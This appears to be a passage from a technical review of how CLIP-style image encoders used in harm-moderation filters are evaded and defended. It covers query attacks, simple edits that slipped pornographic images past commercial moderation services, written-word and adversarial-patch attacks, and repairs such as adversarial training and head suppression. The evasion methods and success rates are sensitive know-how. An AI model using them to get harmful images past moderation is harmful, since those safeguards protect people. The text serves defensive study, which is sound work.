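The clustering can be measured by the average similarity over all pairs of texts. If every embedding has length 1 and ē is the average of all of them, this equals ‖ē‖². In one of the encoders, pairs of different texts had an average similarity of 0.71, so the average embedding has a length of about √0.71, or 0.84. If the embeddings were evenly spread, that length would be nearly zero. About 71% of a typical embedding's squared length therefore lies along the shared direction and carries no information about the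 particular text, which leaves only about 29% for distinguishing a threat from a recipe.

The repair removes the shared part and stretches what is left back to length 1:

ẽ = (e − ē) / ‖e − ē‖

After this step the embeddings are centred on zero, so unrelated texts score around 0 on average instead of 0.71. Pushing a text along the old shared direction no longer makes it more similar to everything else. The operator has to estimate ē only once, from ordinary text, and Liang and colleagues found that more than about 100 samples were enough. The encoder stays the same, but the operator must also apply the correction to the stored embeddings and then choose new thresholds or retrain the head.

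When Liang and colleagues tested the correction with three types of trained head, it removed most or all of the damage and made the filters somewhat more accurate on unaltered text. The gain in accuracy is a good reason to use it even without attackers. As a defence it has passed only a weak test, because they tried it on suffixes they had found before making the correction, and an informed attacker would search again on the corrected embeddings.

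### How much a private copy is worth

An operator could also modify a public model privately before using it. The best measurements of how much this helps come from a study of a different kind of detector. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) examined Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. Magika does not compare embeddings with stored concepts, but attackers could obtain it just as they could a public encoder, because Google had released it with the same weights that Gmail used.

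With full knowledge of the weights, an attacker who changed ten bytes could make Magika misidentify 90% of files. Nasr and colleagues then gave the defender various secrets and let the attacker train substitutes:

- The defender retrained the model privately, with the same design but different random numbers. An attack built on one substitute now worked on only 35% of files with ten changed bytes. As the attacker trained more substitutes, success came close to the level with full knowledge.
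- The defender kept secret which parts of a file the model reads. A single substitute did badly against this, but an attacker with up to 4,096 substitutes, each reading different parts, again succeeded more than 90% of the time. Sending test files to the system to narrow down the choice made the attack cheaper.
- The defender altered the public copy so that its gradients pointed in different directions from those of the private one. This too helped until the attacker trained more substitutes by the same method.
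- The defender scrambled the file's bytes with a secret key before the model read them, using one round of AES, a standard cipher, and trained the model on scrambled files. Against 512 substitutes trained with other keys, an attacker needed 50 changed bytes to reach a success rate of just 20%.

Google's engineers have put the scrambling defence into Gmail, where it adds less than a microsecond per file. It fits Kerckhoffs's principle better than the other measures, although an attacker who obtained the key and the private weights could still break it.

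For a similarity filter, private fine-tuning and secret cropping are the easiest of these measures to copy, but they only made attacks take more effort. X-Transfer suggests that they may help even less with CLIP, because its patterns worked on encoders that other organisations had trained on other data. The scrambling defence is harder to adopt because public image encoders don't work on scrambled pictures, so the operator would have to train a new one. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the method works for file types because they differ so much, and warn that accuracy might fall on harder tasks. Even for Magika, further rounds of AES significantly reduced accuracy.

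### Attacks that only see the answers

An attacker without a good substitute can learn from the filter's replies. Some services return a score with each decision. The attacker can submit an image x, then the same image with a small change of size h in some direction u, and compare the scores s:

slope along u ≈ (s(x + hu) − s(x)) / h

Measuring the slope for one value in an image gives one component of the gradient. Measuring it for every value in a 224 by 224 colour image would take more than 150,000 queries for a single gradient. Practical attacks therefore test random directions or change many pixels at once, and keep the changes that help.

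If the service returns only "accepted" or "rejected", the attacker can start from an image that passes and gradually change it to resemble the forbidden one. Whenever the service rejects a version, the attacker steps back and tries a different change. The attacker continues along the filter's boundary in this way until the image looks almost like the forbidden one but still passes.

When the attacker sees only the classifier's decision, each reply carries very little information, so the attack needs many queries. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) report in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that, against an undefended classifier, one standard attack of this kind needs about 20,000 to 24,000 queries per image and another about 30,000 to 35,000. Attacks that use scores need fewer queries, but an operator can easily hinder them by rounding the scores,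 adding noise or returning only the decision.

Attackers can also save queries by choosing more carefully what to change. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) describes attacks on the image detectors of major cloud platforms. These attacks first divided the picture into meaningful regions and needed a few thousand queries, while earlier attacks had needed millions.

### Tests of commercial moderation services

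Commercial moderation services are a realistic target for attackers with partial knowledge of the filter, since anyone can submit images but the provider keeps the model private. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of the State-of-the-Art Content Moderation Image Classifiers*, Seong (2023) tried various adversarial attacks on services that detect pornography and reported the weaknesses to the affected platforms.

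Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, ran a much larger test, with about 600,000 queries to services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI, to see how far someone could get without any optimisation. They used seven simple edits of the kind found in any image program: three fixed colour changes, and four kinds of blur or noise with adjustable strength. The edits did not depend on the services' replies. For each service, they edited the pornographic images that it had flagged and counted how many then passed.

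A strong enough blur hides anything, so the researchers limited the adjustable edits using structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images. The last column of the table shows the result for one kind of noise at the greatest strength that kept this similarity at 0.6 or above.

| Service | Flagged when unaltered | Passed after the most effective colour change | Passed after limited noise |
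|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 96.2% | 44.0% | 45.5% |
| Google Cloud SafeSearch | 98.5% | 6.3% | 31.7% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 91.2% | 8.1% | 30.4% |

The ranking depends partly on what the researchers counted as a rejection. They counted any label from Amazon's service, but for Google's they required a rating of at least "likely".

They also tested OpenAI's service on other material. The most effective colour change got 34.7% of the flagged images from *UnsafeBench* through, compared with 8.1% of the pornographic ones. Within *UnsafeBench*, images of self-harm were the easiest to get through and violent ones the hardest. Plain pornography probably scores far above the threshold, while *UnsafeBench* includes many borderline images that a small change can push below it.

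Without a limit on the damage to the images, two kinds of noise got at least 99.6% of the pornographic images past OpenAI's service at some strength. Those figures are weak evidence of evasion, because the higher strengths may leave little of the image to see. The figures in the table may be too low, because they measure one edit at a time rather than the best edit for each image.

The study is only indirect evidence about similarity filters because it tests moderation services in general. OpenAI says its service is built on GPT-4o, a large vision-language model, and Amazon and Google disclose little about theirs. The study does show that keeping a model secret gives limited protection against people who know nothing about it and make no calculations.

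### Detecting series of similar queries

Query attacks send thousands of nearly identical images, which gives operators a way to detect them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed in 2019 that a service should store past queries and look for such series. *AdvQDet* (2024) describes the general scheme, called stateful detection. The service finds the stored query most similar to each new one and treats a close match as a sign of an attack. The version by Chen and colleagues encodes each query and compares it with others from the same account. It is therefore also a similarity filter, with the attacker's own earlier queries as the stored examples.

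An attacker can get around a detector that checks each account separately by opening several accounts, so Blacklight, a detector that Li and colleagues published in 2022, uses one database for all users. It cuts each image into segments, turns some of them into short codes and looks for images that share many codes with an earlier one.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) identifies two problems with comparing individual queries in this way. Harmless queries are sometimes very similar, which causes false alarms, and an attacker who knows about the comparison can make the queries different enough to stay below the similarity threshold. Feng and colleagues demonstrated the second problem in 2023 with OARS, an adaptive attack. The attacker first tests the detector to learn how different two queries have to be, then adds enough random variation to each query.

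Lee and colleagues used object classifiers to test how often Blacklight detects attacks and how often it raises false alarms. They gave it 100 series of 50 queries from various attacks and 100 series of frames from fixed cameras. With its recommended settings, Blacklight flagged every attack, but it also flagged 96 of the 100 camera series in the test with ImageNet models and all 100 in the test with small photographs. Settings that removed the false alarms reduced the number of detected attacks to 41 out of 100 in the first test and 53 in the second. An upload platform would face the same difficulty, since users post bursts of similar photographs and thousands of people share copies of the same meme.

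They then ran two attacks adapted with OARS on 20 images from each collection, with a limit of 50,000 queries per image. Against Blacklight, neither attack succeeded on the small photographs. On ImageNet, one succeeded on 35% of the images after an average of about 23,000 queries, and the other on 55% after about 41,000. Blacklight therefore stopped many of the attacks, but those that succeeded did not need many more queries than attacks on an undefended classifier.

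Lee and colleagues propose adding a second check. Their detector first collects similar queries, then applies a statistical test for a trend in the classifier's scores. Each query in an attack depends on earlier replies, so the scores drift over time, whereas scores for camera frames do not. The detector flagged all 100 attack series and none of the harmless ones, and needed an average of between 20 and 45 queries to recognise an attack. The OARS attacks never succeeded against its first stage, but they were designed to defeat similarity checks. The study includes no attack that tries to hide the trend in the scores, so the second stage has yet to be tested against an adaptive attack.

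Rate limits also rely on the attack needing many queries. If an account may submit 100 images a day, an attack with 20,000 queries takes 200 days per image. With 100 accounts it takes two days, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the operator controls new accounts. Neither rate limits nor stateful detection affects someone who prepares an image on public encoders and uploads it once. They also wouldn't stop the simple edits that Alecci and colleagues tested, since each edited image needs only one upload.

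## Experiments with writing and patches in the image

Sticking a handwritten note on an object or typing a word across a photograph changes a small area of the image completely and leaves the rest as it was. A limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value rules out such edits, although anyone can make them and they can work in printed pictures and photographed scenes. Researchers have concentrated on two kinds. In a typographic attack, readable words in the image shift the encoder's output away from what the picture shows. An adversarial patch is a small, visible pattern that an attacker has computed to mislead the encoder.

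### Why an image encoder learns to read

CLIP learned to recognise writing in images without being programmed to, because captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the title on a book cover, the name above a shop or the brand on a packet. An encoder that can recognise letters matches more of these pictures with their captions, so training strengthens that ability. After training, a picture of the word "taxi" and a picture of a taxi both have embeddings similar to that of the typed word "taxi".

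In a 2021 study, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI examined what individual neurons in CLIP respond to. Some neurons responded to photographs of a thing, drawings of it and its written name. When the researchers attached a handwritten "iPod" label to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The attacker needs only pen and paper and no access to the encoder.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced how written words get into the embedding. Most CLIP image encoders are vision transformers, which cut the image into square tiles and process them in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, each of which computes a weighted average of information from the tiles and adds it to a running summary of the whole image. The final summary becomes the embedding. The researchers wrote wrong labels on photographs of 100 kinds of object, then trained a linear classifier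 on the summary after each layer to recover the written label. The classifier did badly in the early layers, but its accuracy rose abruptly in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the last layer in every encoder they tested.

### How often the written word wins

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test with real photographs. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The researchers also made a copy of each photograph with the writing covered up, and another with the word typed back onto the note. They then tested whether the encoder's embedding of each image was more similar to its embedding of the object's name or of the word on the note.

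Across 99 encoders, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points with handwriting and 36 with typed words. The table lists the percentage accuracy of some of these encoders and of four chatbots, which had to choose between the same two answers.

| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 99.1 | 40.1 | 26.6 |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 at higher resolution | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
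| CLIP trained on LAION data, ViT-L/14 | 99.1 | 62.5 | 48.2 |
| SigLIP, ViT-L/16 at higher resolution | 99.7 | 87.3 | 81.7 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the two OpenAI encoders in the table followed the note more often than the object. This matters for filters because the Stable Diffusion safety checker uses OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The LLaVA chatbots use the higher-resolution version of that encoder, and SafeCLIP takes its embedding from the chatbot's encoder.

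The average also includes 13 encoders whose accuracy changed by less than two points. All 13 had relatively little training, and they recognised only 73% to 91% of the objects when the writing was covered. They had probably not learned to read. Without them, the average drop is about 30 points.

Training data made a large difference between encoders of the same design. One trained on a web collection called CommonPool kept 88.7% accuracy. Another, trained only on the CommonPool images and captions that OpenAI's CLIP had scored as most similar, kept 71.2%. Westerhoff and colleagues think this selection passed on CLIP's weakness. This is likely because CLIP gives high scores to pictures whose captions repeat the writing in them, so the selection favours such pictures. Larger notes did more damage, and encoders with smaller tiles tended to be more vulnerable, perhaps because they resolve letters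 better. The number of parameters made no clear difference to the encoders. Larger language models made the chatbots more resistant, but telling a chatbot not to be fooled by typographic attacks had almost no effect.

Typed words fooled the encoders on most photographs where handwriting did. Among encoders with at least 90% accuracy on the covered notes, handwriting fooled the encoder on an average of 359 photographs, and the typed word also fooled it on 341 of those. A person uploading a picture therefore gains little by staging a real scene with handwriting in it.

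Protection against small pixel changes doesn't carry over to writing. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) evaluated 22 vision-language models, including ordinary CLIP, the newer SigLIP 2 and six adversarially trained "robust CLIP" encoders. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 images with misleading written labels, the robust encoders averaged 31.6% accuracy, below ordinary CLIP. SigLIP 2 did best overall. Heat maps of the image areas that contributed most to each classification were smoother after adversarial training but still concentrated on the writing.

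These tests don't measure the worst case. Each *SCAM* photograph carries one word, which the researchers did not tailor to any encoder. An attacker with a public encoder could try thousands of words on the same picture and keep the most effective one. *Less is More* (2023) came closer to this. For each object class, it finds the class that OpenAI's CLIP most often confuses with it and writes that class's name on the image.

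### What the results mean for a harm filter

Almost all of this evidence concerns ordinary object labels. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) is motivated by CLIP-based detectors of hateful content, but all its experiments use ImageNet pictures and class names. None of the studies so far counted how many harmful pictures got past a harm filter after harmless words were written on them.

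Whether results on object labels apply to a filter depends on how the filter uses its similarities. Suppose a photograph of a pistol has a similarity of 0.27 to "a gun" and 0.17 to "a taxi" (invented numbers), and adding a note with the word "taxi" changes these to 0.25 and 0.29. *SCAM* would count this as an error because "a taxi" now has the higher similarity. A filter that blocks anything with a similarity above 0.23 to "a gun" would still block the picture, because it doesn't use the similarity to "a taxi". The note would get the picture past this filter only if it lowered the similarity to "a gun" to 0.23 or less, and a two-way choice doesn't measure how far that similarity falls.

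A filter with competing categories is more exposed. If the writing led to a similarity of 0.29 for SafeCLIP's neutral category and 0.25 for guns, and the other categories were negligible, the share for guns would be 1 / (1 + e⁴), or about 2%, far below the 0.6 needed to flag the image. It is unknown whether a written word can raise the neutral category's similarity that much, since the category's phrases describe ordinary pictures in general, not one object.

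The results apply more directly to false alarms. The *SCAM* photographs show that a written word can make an image more similar to that word, so the word "gun" on a poster or in a news headline might push a harmless picture over the threshold. An attacker could do this deliberately to get someone else's picture blocked.

One study did involve harm filters, but they checked the text prompt rather than the picture. In *Not Just Text*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested image generators that accept a picture along with a text prompt and use CLIP to interpret the picture. They wrote words on portrait photographs and asked for a harmless change of style. The generated pictures moved towards the meaning of the written words, including words for nudity and gore. Five kinds of prompt filter let the request through because the prompt contained nothing objectionable.

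Cheng and colleagues then ran the Stable Diffusion safety checker on the results and reported a "defense rate", which appears to be the share of generated pictures that the checker flagged. Across four generators, the rate averaged 16.6% when the written word concerned nudity, 4.0% when it concerned gore, and 1.9% when it was "hat". The study's main results do not give the number of generated pictures that were actually explicit or gory, so these figures are not detection rates, and the 83.4% that passed in the nudity test may include many harmless portraits. The experiment shows that writing in a picture can carry a request past filters that check only the prompt, but it does not test whether writing can hide a harmful picture from a filter.

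### Repairs to the encoder

The repairs that researchers have proposed differ in where they intervene, which determines what an operator would have to change.

In 2022 Materzyńska and colleagues multiplied an encoder's embeddings by a learned matrix, without changing the encoder itself. They trained the matrix to keep the part of the embedding that describes the object and discard the part that describes the writing. A filter's operator would apply the same matrix to the stored embeddings. The same year, Ilharco and colleagues introduced PAINT, which trains the encoder further on pictures with misleading text and then averages the new weights with the old ones. An operator who uses PAINT has to encode every stored picture again.

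Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, defended CLIP by changing only its text embeddings. In their tests, misleading writing had reduced CLIP's average accuracy from 61.55% to 34.59%. They insert a learned token before each class name so that the text embeddings match the objects in an image more closely than the writing. A filter that compares images with typed phrases could use this method without changing its image encoder. The method would not help a filter that compares images with stored images or has a trained head, because the image embeddings stay the same.

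*Less is More* removed images containing writing from the training data, or blurred the written areas, and trained new CLIP models on the edited data. Few operators could afford to train a new model for a filter.

Hufe and colleagues, in the *Dyslexify* study, switched off the parts of the encoder that carry writing into the summary. Their method needs no further training:

1. Add words to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measure what share of each head's attention goes to that area.
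2. Rank the heads by this share.
3. Switch off the heads in that order, skipping any whose removal doesn't improve accuracy on photographs with misleading words.
4. Stop when accuracy on ordinary photographs would fall by one percentage point.

In the smallest encoder, this removed 8 of 144 heads and raised accuracy on photographs with misleading words from 46.9% to 66.8%. Across five encoders, the gains on this test were between 17 and 22 points. The method protects only the summary, but LLaVA and similar chatbots also use information from the individual tiles, which still contains the writing. A similarity filter normally uses only the summary, so the method is better suited to filters than to chatbots.

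Two studies intervene at similar points. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) estimates the direction in which added text moves the encoder's internal activity and subtracts that direction. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) identifies the components that encode writing and alters them without retraining. This also improved the answers of several chatbots.

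The most extensive comparison is by Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. To find the reading heads without labelled images, they broke down each head's output into many simple features, collected the images that activated each feature most, and calculated the average cosine similarity between those images. The score is low for a feature that responds to writing, because its images might show a bottle, a book and a street sign, whereas the images for a feature that responds to ducks resemble each other. Heads with unusually low average scores are probably reading heads. A second method finds them by measuring how much areas with text contribute to each feature. The system then directs the attention of these heads away from the tiles, so that they add nothing from the picture to the summary.

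The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five encoders. The last column uses 5,000 photographs to which an AI image editor had added neon signs, watermarks and other writing.

| Repair | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Materzyńska's photographs | PAINT photographs | AI-edited photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
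| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Liu, heads chosen by image similarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Liu, heads chosen by text contribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |

Liu and colleagues report gains of "up to 46.9%" with at most about 1% lost accuracy. The 46.9 is a gain in percentage points for one encoder, whose accuracy rose from 39.4% to 86.2% on Materzyńska's set of fewer than 200 photographs. On RTA-100 the average gain was about 15 points, and the repaired encoders still got nearly 30% of the images wrong. The 1% loss is also an average, and the largest encoder lost 3.3 points on ordinary photographs. A version that suppresses a head only when its output is stronger than usual reduced this loss to 0.4 points, but protected less well.

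The choice of heads matters. When the researchers switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, the average change in accuracy on images with writing ranged from −5.1 to +7.9 points across encoders.

Both studies tested encoders that other groups trained on LAION data. Neither reports results for OpenAI's own encoders, which are more vulnerable and are used in released filters.

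### An attacker who knows about the repair

None of these repairs has passed an adaptive test. The researchers tried them on ready-made images, whose writing was not designed to defeat the repair. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive tests are standard practice but consider one "not feasible" because an attacker cannot calculate a gradient for a written word.

That reason isn't convincing, because an attacker can do without gradients by trying many words, typefaces, sizes and positions and keeping whatever works against the repaired encoder. This search needs only the encoder's outputs, and the researchers have published their repaired models. An attacker who doesn't need the words to be readable can also calculate gradients for the pixels in the written area.

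Liu and colleagues say more about what an informed attacker might do. They found that the selected heads respond to scrambled letters almost as they do to real words, so changing the wording or typeface probably won't defeat the repair. They did not test writing that looks very different from ordinary print, or attacks that work through heads the method leaves on, though they call both plausible. An attacker could also target the version that suppresses heads only when they are unusually active, by looking for writing that influences the embedding while keeping each head's activity just below its limit.

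In the *Dyslexify* study, Hufe and colleagues also tested a much simpler defence, which worked better. They ran a standard text detector on each image, blurred every area where it found writing and passed the result to the unmodified encoder. On the photographs with misleading words, blurring was more accurate than *Dyslexify* for all five encoders, with accuracy between 68.5% and 80.8% compared with 66.8% to 78.6%. It changed accuracy on ordinary photographs by no more than 0.3 points. However, the detector has to run on every image, and an informed attacker could use lettering that it misses or place words across the harmful part of the picture so that the filter blurs what it should be checking.

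### What a filter loses if it cannot read

A harm filter often benefits from being able to read text in images. A hateful meme may be a slur or slogan on a harmless photograph, and a threat may be a picture of a handwritten note. An encoder that can't read has little chance of recognising either.

Hufe and colleagues measured the loss by testing how often their encoders matched a picture of a single word to the right word in a list. With the shorter lists, one medium-sized encoder's accuracy fell from 65.8% to 35.5%, and losses across all the tests ranged from 8 to 30 points. They advise against using the repaired encoders where text matters. Liu and colleagues expect a similar loss but did not measure it.

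The classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested already had difficulty with hateful images. Removing a classifier's ability to read text would probably make it worse at detecting these images, but might have little effect on a filter for nudity or gore.

An operator can check the writing and the picture separately. A text detector finds the writing, a text filter checks the words, and the image filter receives a copy with the writing blurred. A harmless word could then no longer offset a violent picture, and the text filter could still flag a slur. The design is plausible, but the blurring experiments tested object labelling rather than harm detection, and an attacker could look for weaknesses in three components instead of one.

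### How an adversarial patch works

A written word in an image exploits a response to text that the encoder learned because it helped match images to captions. A patch can exploit anything that moves the embedding, even if it means nothing to people.

Brown and colleagues at Google introduced adversarial patches in 2017. They wanted a sticker that would make a classifier give the same wrong answer wherever someone placed it and whatever else was in the scene. A pattern that an attacker has optimised for one photograph usually stops working when it moves or turns slightly. They therefore optimised the average result over many situations, a method that Athalye and colleagues had developed shortly before for physical objects and called expectation over transformation. If A(p, x, l, t) is the image x with the patch p at position l, after a change of size and angle t, the objective is:

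maximise over p the average of log P(target | A(p, x, l, t)), over images x, positions l and transformations t

P is the probability that the classifier gives to the class the attacker wants. Each optimisation step draws some images, positions, sizes and angles at random, pastes the patch in accordingly, and computes the gradient only for the patch's pixels, which can change by any amount. Against a similarity filter with a stored concept c, the attacker would instead minimise the average of cos(f(A(p, x, l, t)), c).

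In the best-known demonstration, a classifier correctly identified a banana on a table, but labelled the scene a toaster with 99% confidence after researchers put a small printed sticker beside the banana. A photograph of a real toaster at the same size was much less effective, so the sticker did more than add a second object.

Someone who uploads a file controls exactly where the patch goes, so they have less need to average over positions and angles. Averaging over images still helps evaders as a group, because it produces one patch that many people can paste into different pictures. Averaging over sizes also helps if the platform shrinks or crops uploads.

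### Why a small area can dominate the embedding

In a vision transformer, a patch covering 2% of an image can outweigh the other 98% because of how attention heads compute their averages. Each head gives every tile a score and turns the scores into weights with a softmax, so a moderately higher score produces a much larger weight.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 256 tiles of 14 by 14 pixels. If all tiles have the same score, five of them together receive 5/256, or about 2%, of the weight. If a patch raises the scores of those five tiles by 5, their share becomes

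5e⁵ / (5e⁵ + 251) ≈ 75%

Suppose the embedding were this average, with the contributions of the picture and the patch equally long and perpendicular. Its similarity to the embedding of the picture alone would be 0.25 / √(0.25² + 0.75²), or about 0.32. A similarity of 0.27 to a stored concept unrelated to the patch would drop to about 0.09. A real encoder has many heads and layers, so this calculation only illustrates how a patch can lower the similarity without covering or damaging the harmful content. Adding ordinary harmless detail can dilute a harmful match in a similar way, though less efficiently.

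Patches were also powerful in experiments on CLIP. In the X-Transfer study, the visible patch did even more damage to unfamiliar encoders than the faint pattern across the whole image. The task was to recognise objects, as in most of the typographic tests. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) also notes that small triggers, including stickers and patterns, can shift CLIP's embedding disproportionately. However, it is about backdoors, where the attacker has tampered with the encoder so that it responds to the trigger. This is a risk for operators who download an encoder from an unreliable source, but it is weaker evidence about patches on an untampered encoder.

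### Certified defences against patches

A patch covers only part of the image, which helps the defender. If the filter can classify the picture from the remaining parts, the patch can't affect the result.

Levine and Feizi's 2020 method classifies many narrow vertical strips of an image separately and takes a vote. A patch m pixels wide can touch at most m + s − 1 strips of width s, so a class that leads by more than twice that number of votes wins whatever the patch contains. With a patch 5 pixels wide and strips 4 pixels wide, at most 8 votes can change. On small photographs, the method guaranteed the correct result for 57.6% of images against a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and it classified 83.8% of unaltered images correctly.

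PatchCleanser, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, works with any image classifier. It covers part of the image with a mask and repeats this with the mask in different positions, chosen so that at least one of them hides the whole patch:

1. Classify the image once with each mask. If all the results agree, return that result.
2. If some disagree with the majority, add a second mask to each of those copies, in every position.
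3. If one of these copies keeps its label under every second mask, return that label. Otherwise return the majority label.

PatchCleanser assumes that a mask hiding the patch reveals the true label, and that covering another part of the image as well shouldn't change that label. Its result is guaranteed to be correct if the classifier labels the unattacked image correctly under every pair of masks. On ImageNet, it labeled 83.9% of unaltered images correctly and guaranteed the correct label for 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image, about 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The guarantee doesn't depend on what the patch contains, so it also covers a small note with writing on it.

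This procedure suits harm filters less well than object classifiers. Suppose a picture shows a pistol in one corner. The mask that hides the pistol makes the picture harmless, and it stays harmless under every second mask, so PatchCleanser would return "harmless" for a picture that the plain filter blocks. An operator could instead block the image if the filter flags any masked copy. A small patch could then cause a miss only if the filter also failed with the patch covered. This stricter rule would cause more false alarms. With 36 masks and a 1% false alarm rate for each, about 30% of harmless images would be blocked if the errors were independent. The real figure should be much lower because the copies are nearly identical. The encoder would still have to process every copy.

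Guarantees for patches covering 2% of the image also assume that the attacker wants to be inconspicuous or can control only a small part of the scene. Someone evading a harm detector does not have to hide the patch. The harmful content has to stay visible to the intended audience, but it may fill only half of the frame, which leaves the other half for patterns, writing or a wide border. Masks large enough to cover these additions would often cover the harmful content too.

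## Tests of defences for the encoder

A patch, a written word and a faint pattern of pixel changes all beat a similarity filter by moving the image's embedding. A defender can therefore try to make the embedding harder to move. Adversarial training does this by changing the encoder's weights, while a test-time defence keeps the weights and tries to cancel the attack on each incoming image. Researchers have tested both on CLIP, mostly against small changes to every pixel. Reported protection ranges from almost none to more than 80%, and much of that range comes from how much the attackers knew about the defence.

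### Adversarial training with TeCoA and FARE

Adversarial training alternates between attack and repair. For each batch of training images, PGD searches within the cap for the changes that raise the training loss L the most. The trainer then adjusts the encoder f to lower the loss on the altered images, and moves on to the next batch. The goal is:

minimise, over the weights of f, the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f, x + δ) ]

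TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a loss that rewards the encoder for keeping the right label under attack. If y is the correct class and t₁ to t_K are the text embeddings of all K classes, the loss is

L_TeCoA = −log( exp(cos(f(x + δ), t_y)) / Σ exp(cos(f(x + δ), t_k)) ), with the sum over all classes k

The fraction is a softmax share like the one in SafeCLIP, and the loss is small when the correct class has a large share. TeCoA needs labelled images and protects only the distinctions between the classes on its list. The embedding may drift in any other direction without penalty. If the list consists of animals and household objects, nothing in the loss preserves the difference between a suggestive picture and a pornographic one.

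FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024, uses no labels. It asks the new encoder to give the attacked image the embedding that the original encoder f_orig gave the unaltered one:

L_FARE = ‖f_orig(x) − f(x + δ)‖²

This suits a similarity filter because an embedding that barely moves keeps nearly the same similarity to every stored concept, including concepts the operator adds later. The operator can also keep using the original text encoder, because the image embeddings stay close to where they were.

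Croce and colleagues trained CLIP encoders with both losses, using two passes through ImageNet and a cap of 4/255. The table gives the zero-shot accuracy, in per cent, of one of these encoders, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-B. The attacker knew everything about the encoder and had the same cap.

| Training | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked | 13 other collections, unaltered | 13 other collections, attacked |
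|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary CLIP) | 71.8 | 0.0 | 71.6 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 67.1 | 35.3 | 56.2 | 31.8 |
| FARE | 62.6 | 23.4 | 60.2 | 28.4 |

TeCoA did better than FARE on ImageNet, whose labels it had trained on. On the other datasets, TeCoA lost 15 points of accuracy on unattacked images, while FARE lost 11. Neither encoder is close to reliable under attack, but ordinary CLIP got every attacked image wrong.

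How much accuracy the encoder loses depends heavily on the training images. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, trained encoders on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection of low-resolution pictures. With a cap of 4/255 in training, average accuracy on 16 collections of unaltered images fell from 61.5% to 35.6% for TeCoA and 46.2% for FARE. Under attack at the same cap, their accuracy was only 10.0% and 3.7%, compared with 23.3% and 21.2% for Croce and colleagues' ImageNet-trained encoders of the same design (ViT-B/32). The comparison is rough because the test collections and starting weights were different, but the gap is large. This matters because papers on test-time defences usually use the Tiny ImageNet versions for comparison.

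Xing and colleagues also measured how far random noise moves the embeddings. Adversarial training reduced that movement by orders of magnitude, and FARE reduced it less than TeCoA did. Xing and colleagues think this lower sensitivity makes the encoders robust but also worse at telling fine details apart.

Training an encoder on attacked images does not always make it less accurate at comparing images with each other. Croce and colleagues tested encoders on sets of three pictures, for which people had judged which of two looked more like the third. Ordinary CLIP agreed with the human choice 87.2% of the time, the FARE encoder 90.6% and the TeCoA encoder 92.3%. Under attack at 4/255, the figures were 0.0%, 74.3% and 81.9%. The researchers suggest that training on attacked images suppresses features that mean nothing to people.

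Robust encoders have the side effect of making images easier to reconstruct from their embeddings. Croce and colleagues started from a grey image and adjusted its pixels until its embedding matched that of a chosen photograph. This produced meaningless noise with ordinary CLIP, but a recognisable version of the photograph with a robust encoder, sometimes including small writing. An operator who stores embeddings of intimate or illegal pictures from a robust encoder would therefore have to guard them much like the pictures themselves.

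### A robust filter for sexual images

The most direct test of a defended similarity filter is also by Croce and colleagues. They put various encoders into their nearest-neighbour filter, which uses 1,500 neutral, suggestive and pornographic reference images that the attacker has never seen. To disguise a pornographic image, the attacker alters it to raise the sum of the cosine similarities between its embedding and those of 16 other neutral pictures. The alteration is capped at 8/255, twice the cap used to train the robust encoders. The search takes 200 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. To cause a false alarm, the attacker does the same with a neutral image and 16 pornographic ones.

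The table gives the results in per cent. DINO is an encoder trained on images alone. DreamSim combines three encoders that its developers adjusted to match human judgements of similarity, and LipSim is the encoder with a certified limit on how fast its embedding can change.

| Encoder | Pornographic images recognised, unaltered | Recognised under attack | Labelled neutral under attack | Neutral images still labelled neutral under attack |
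|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 91.6 | 4.2 | 89.0 | 1.0 |
| CLIP with FARE | 92.2 | 75.0 | 18.6 | 50.6 |
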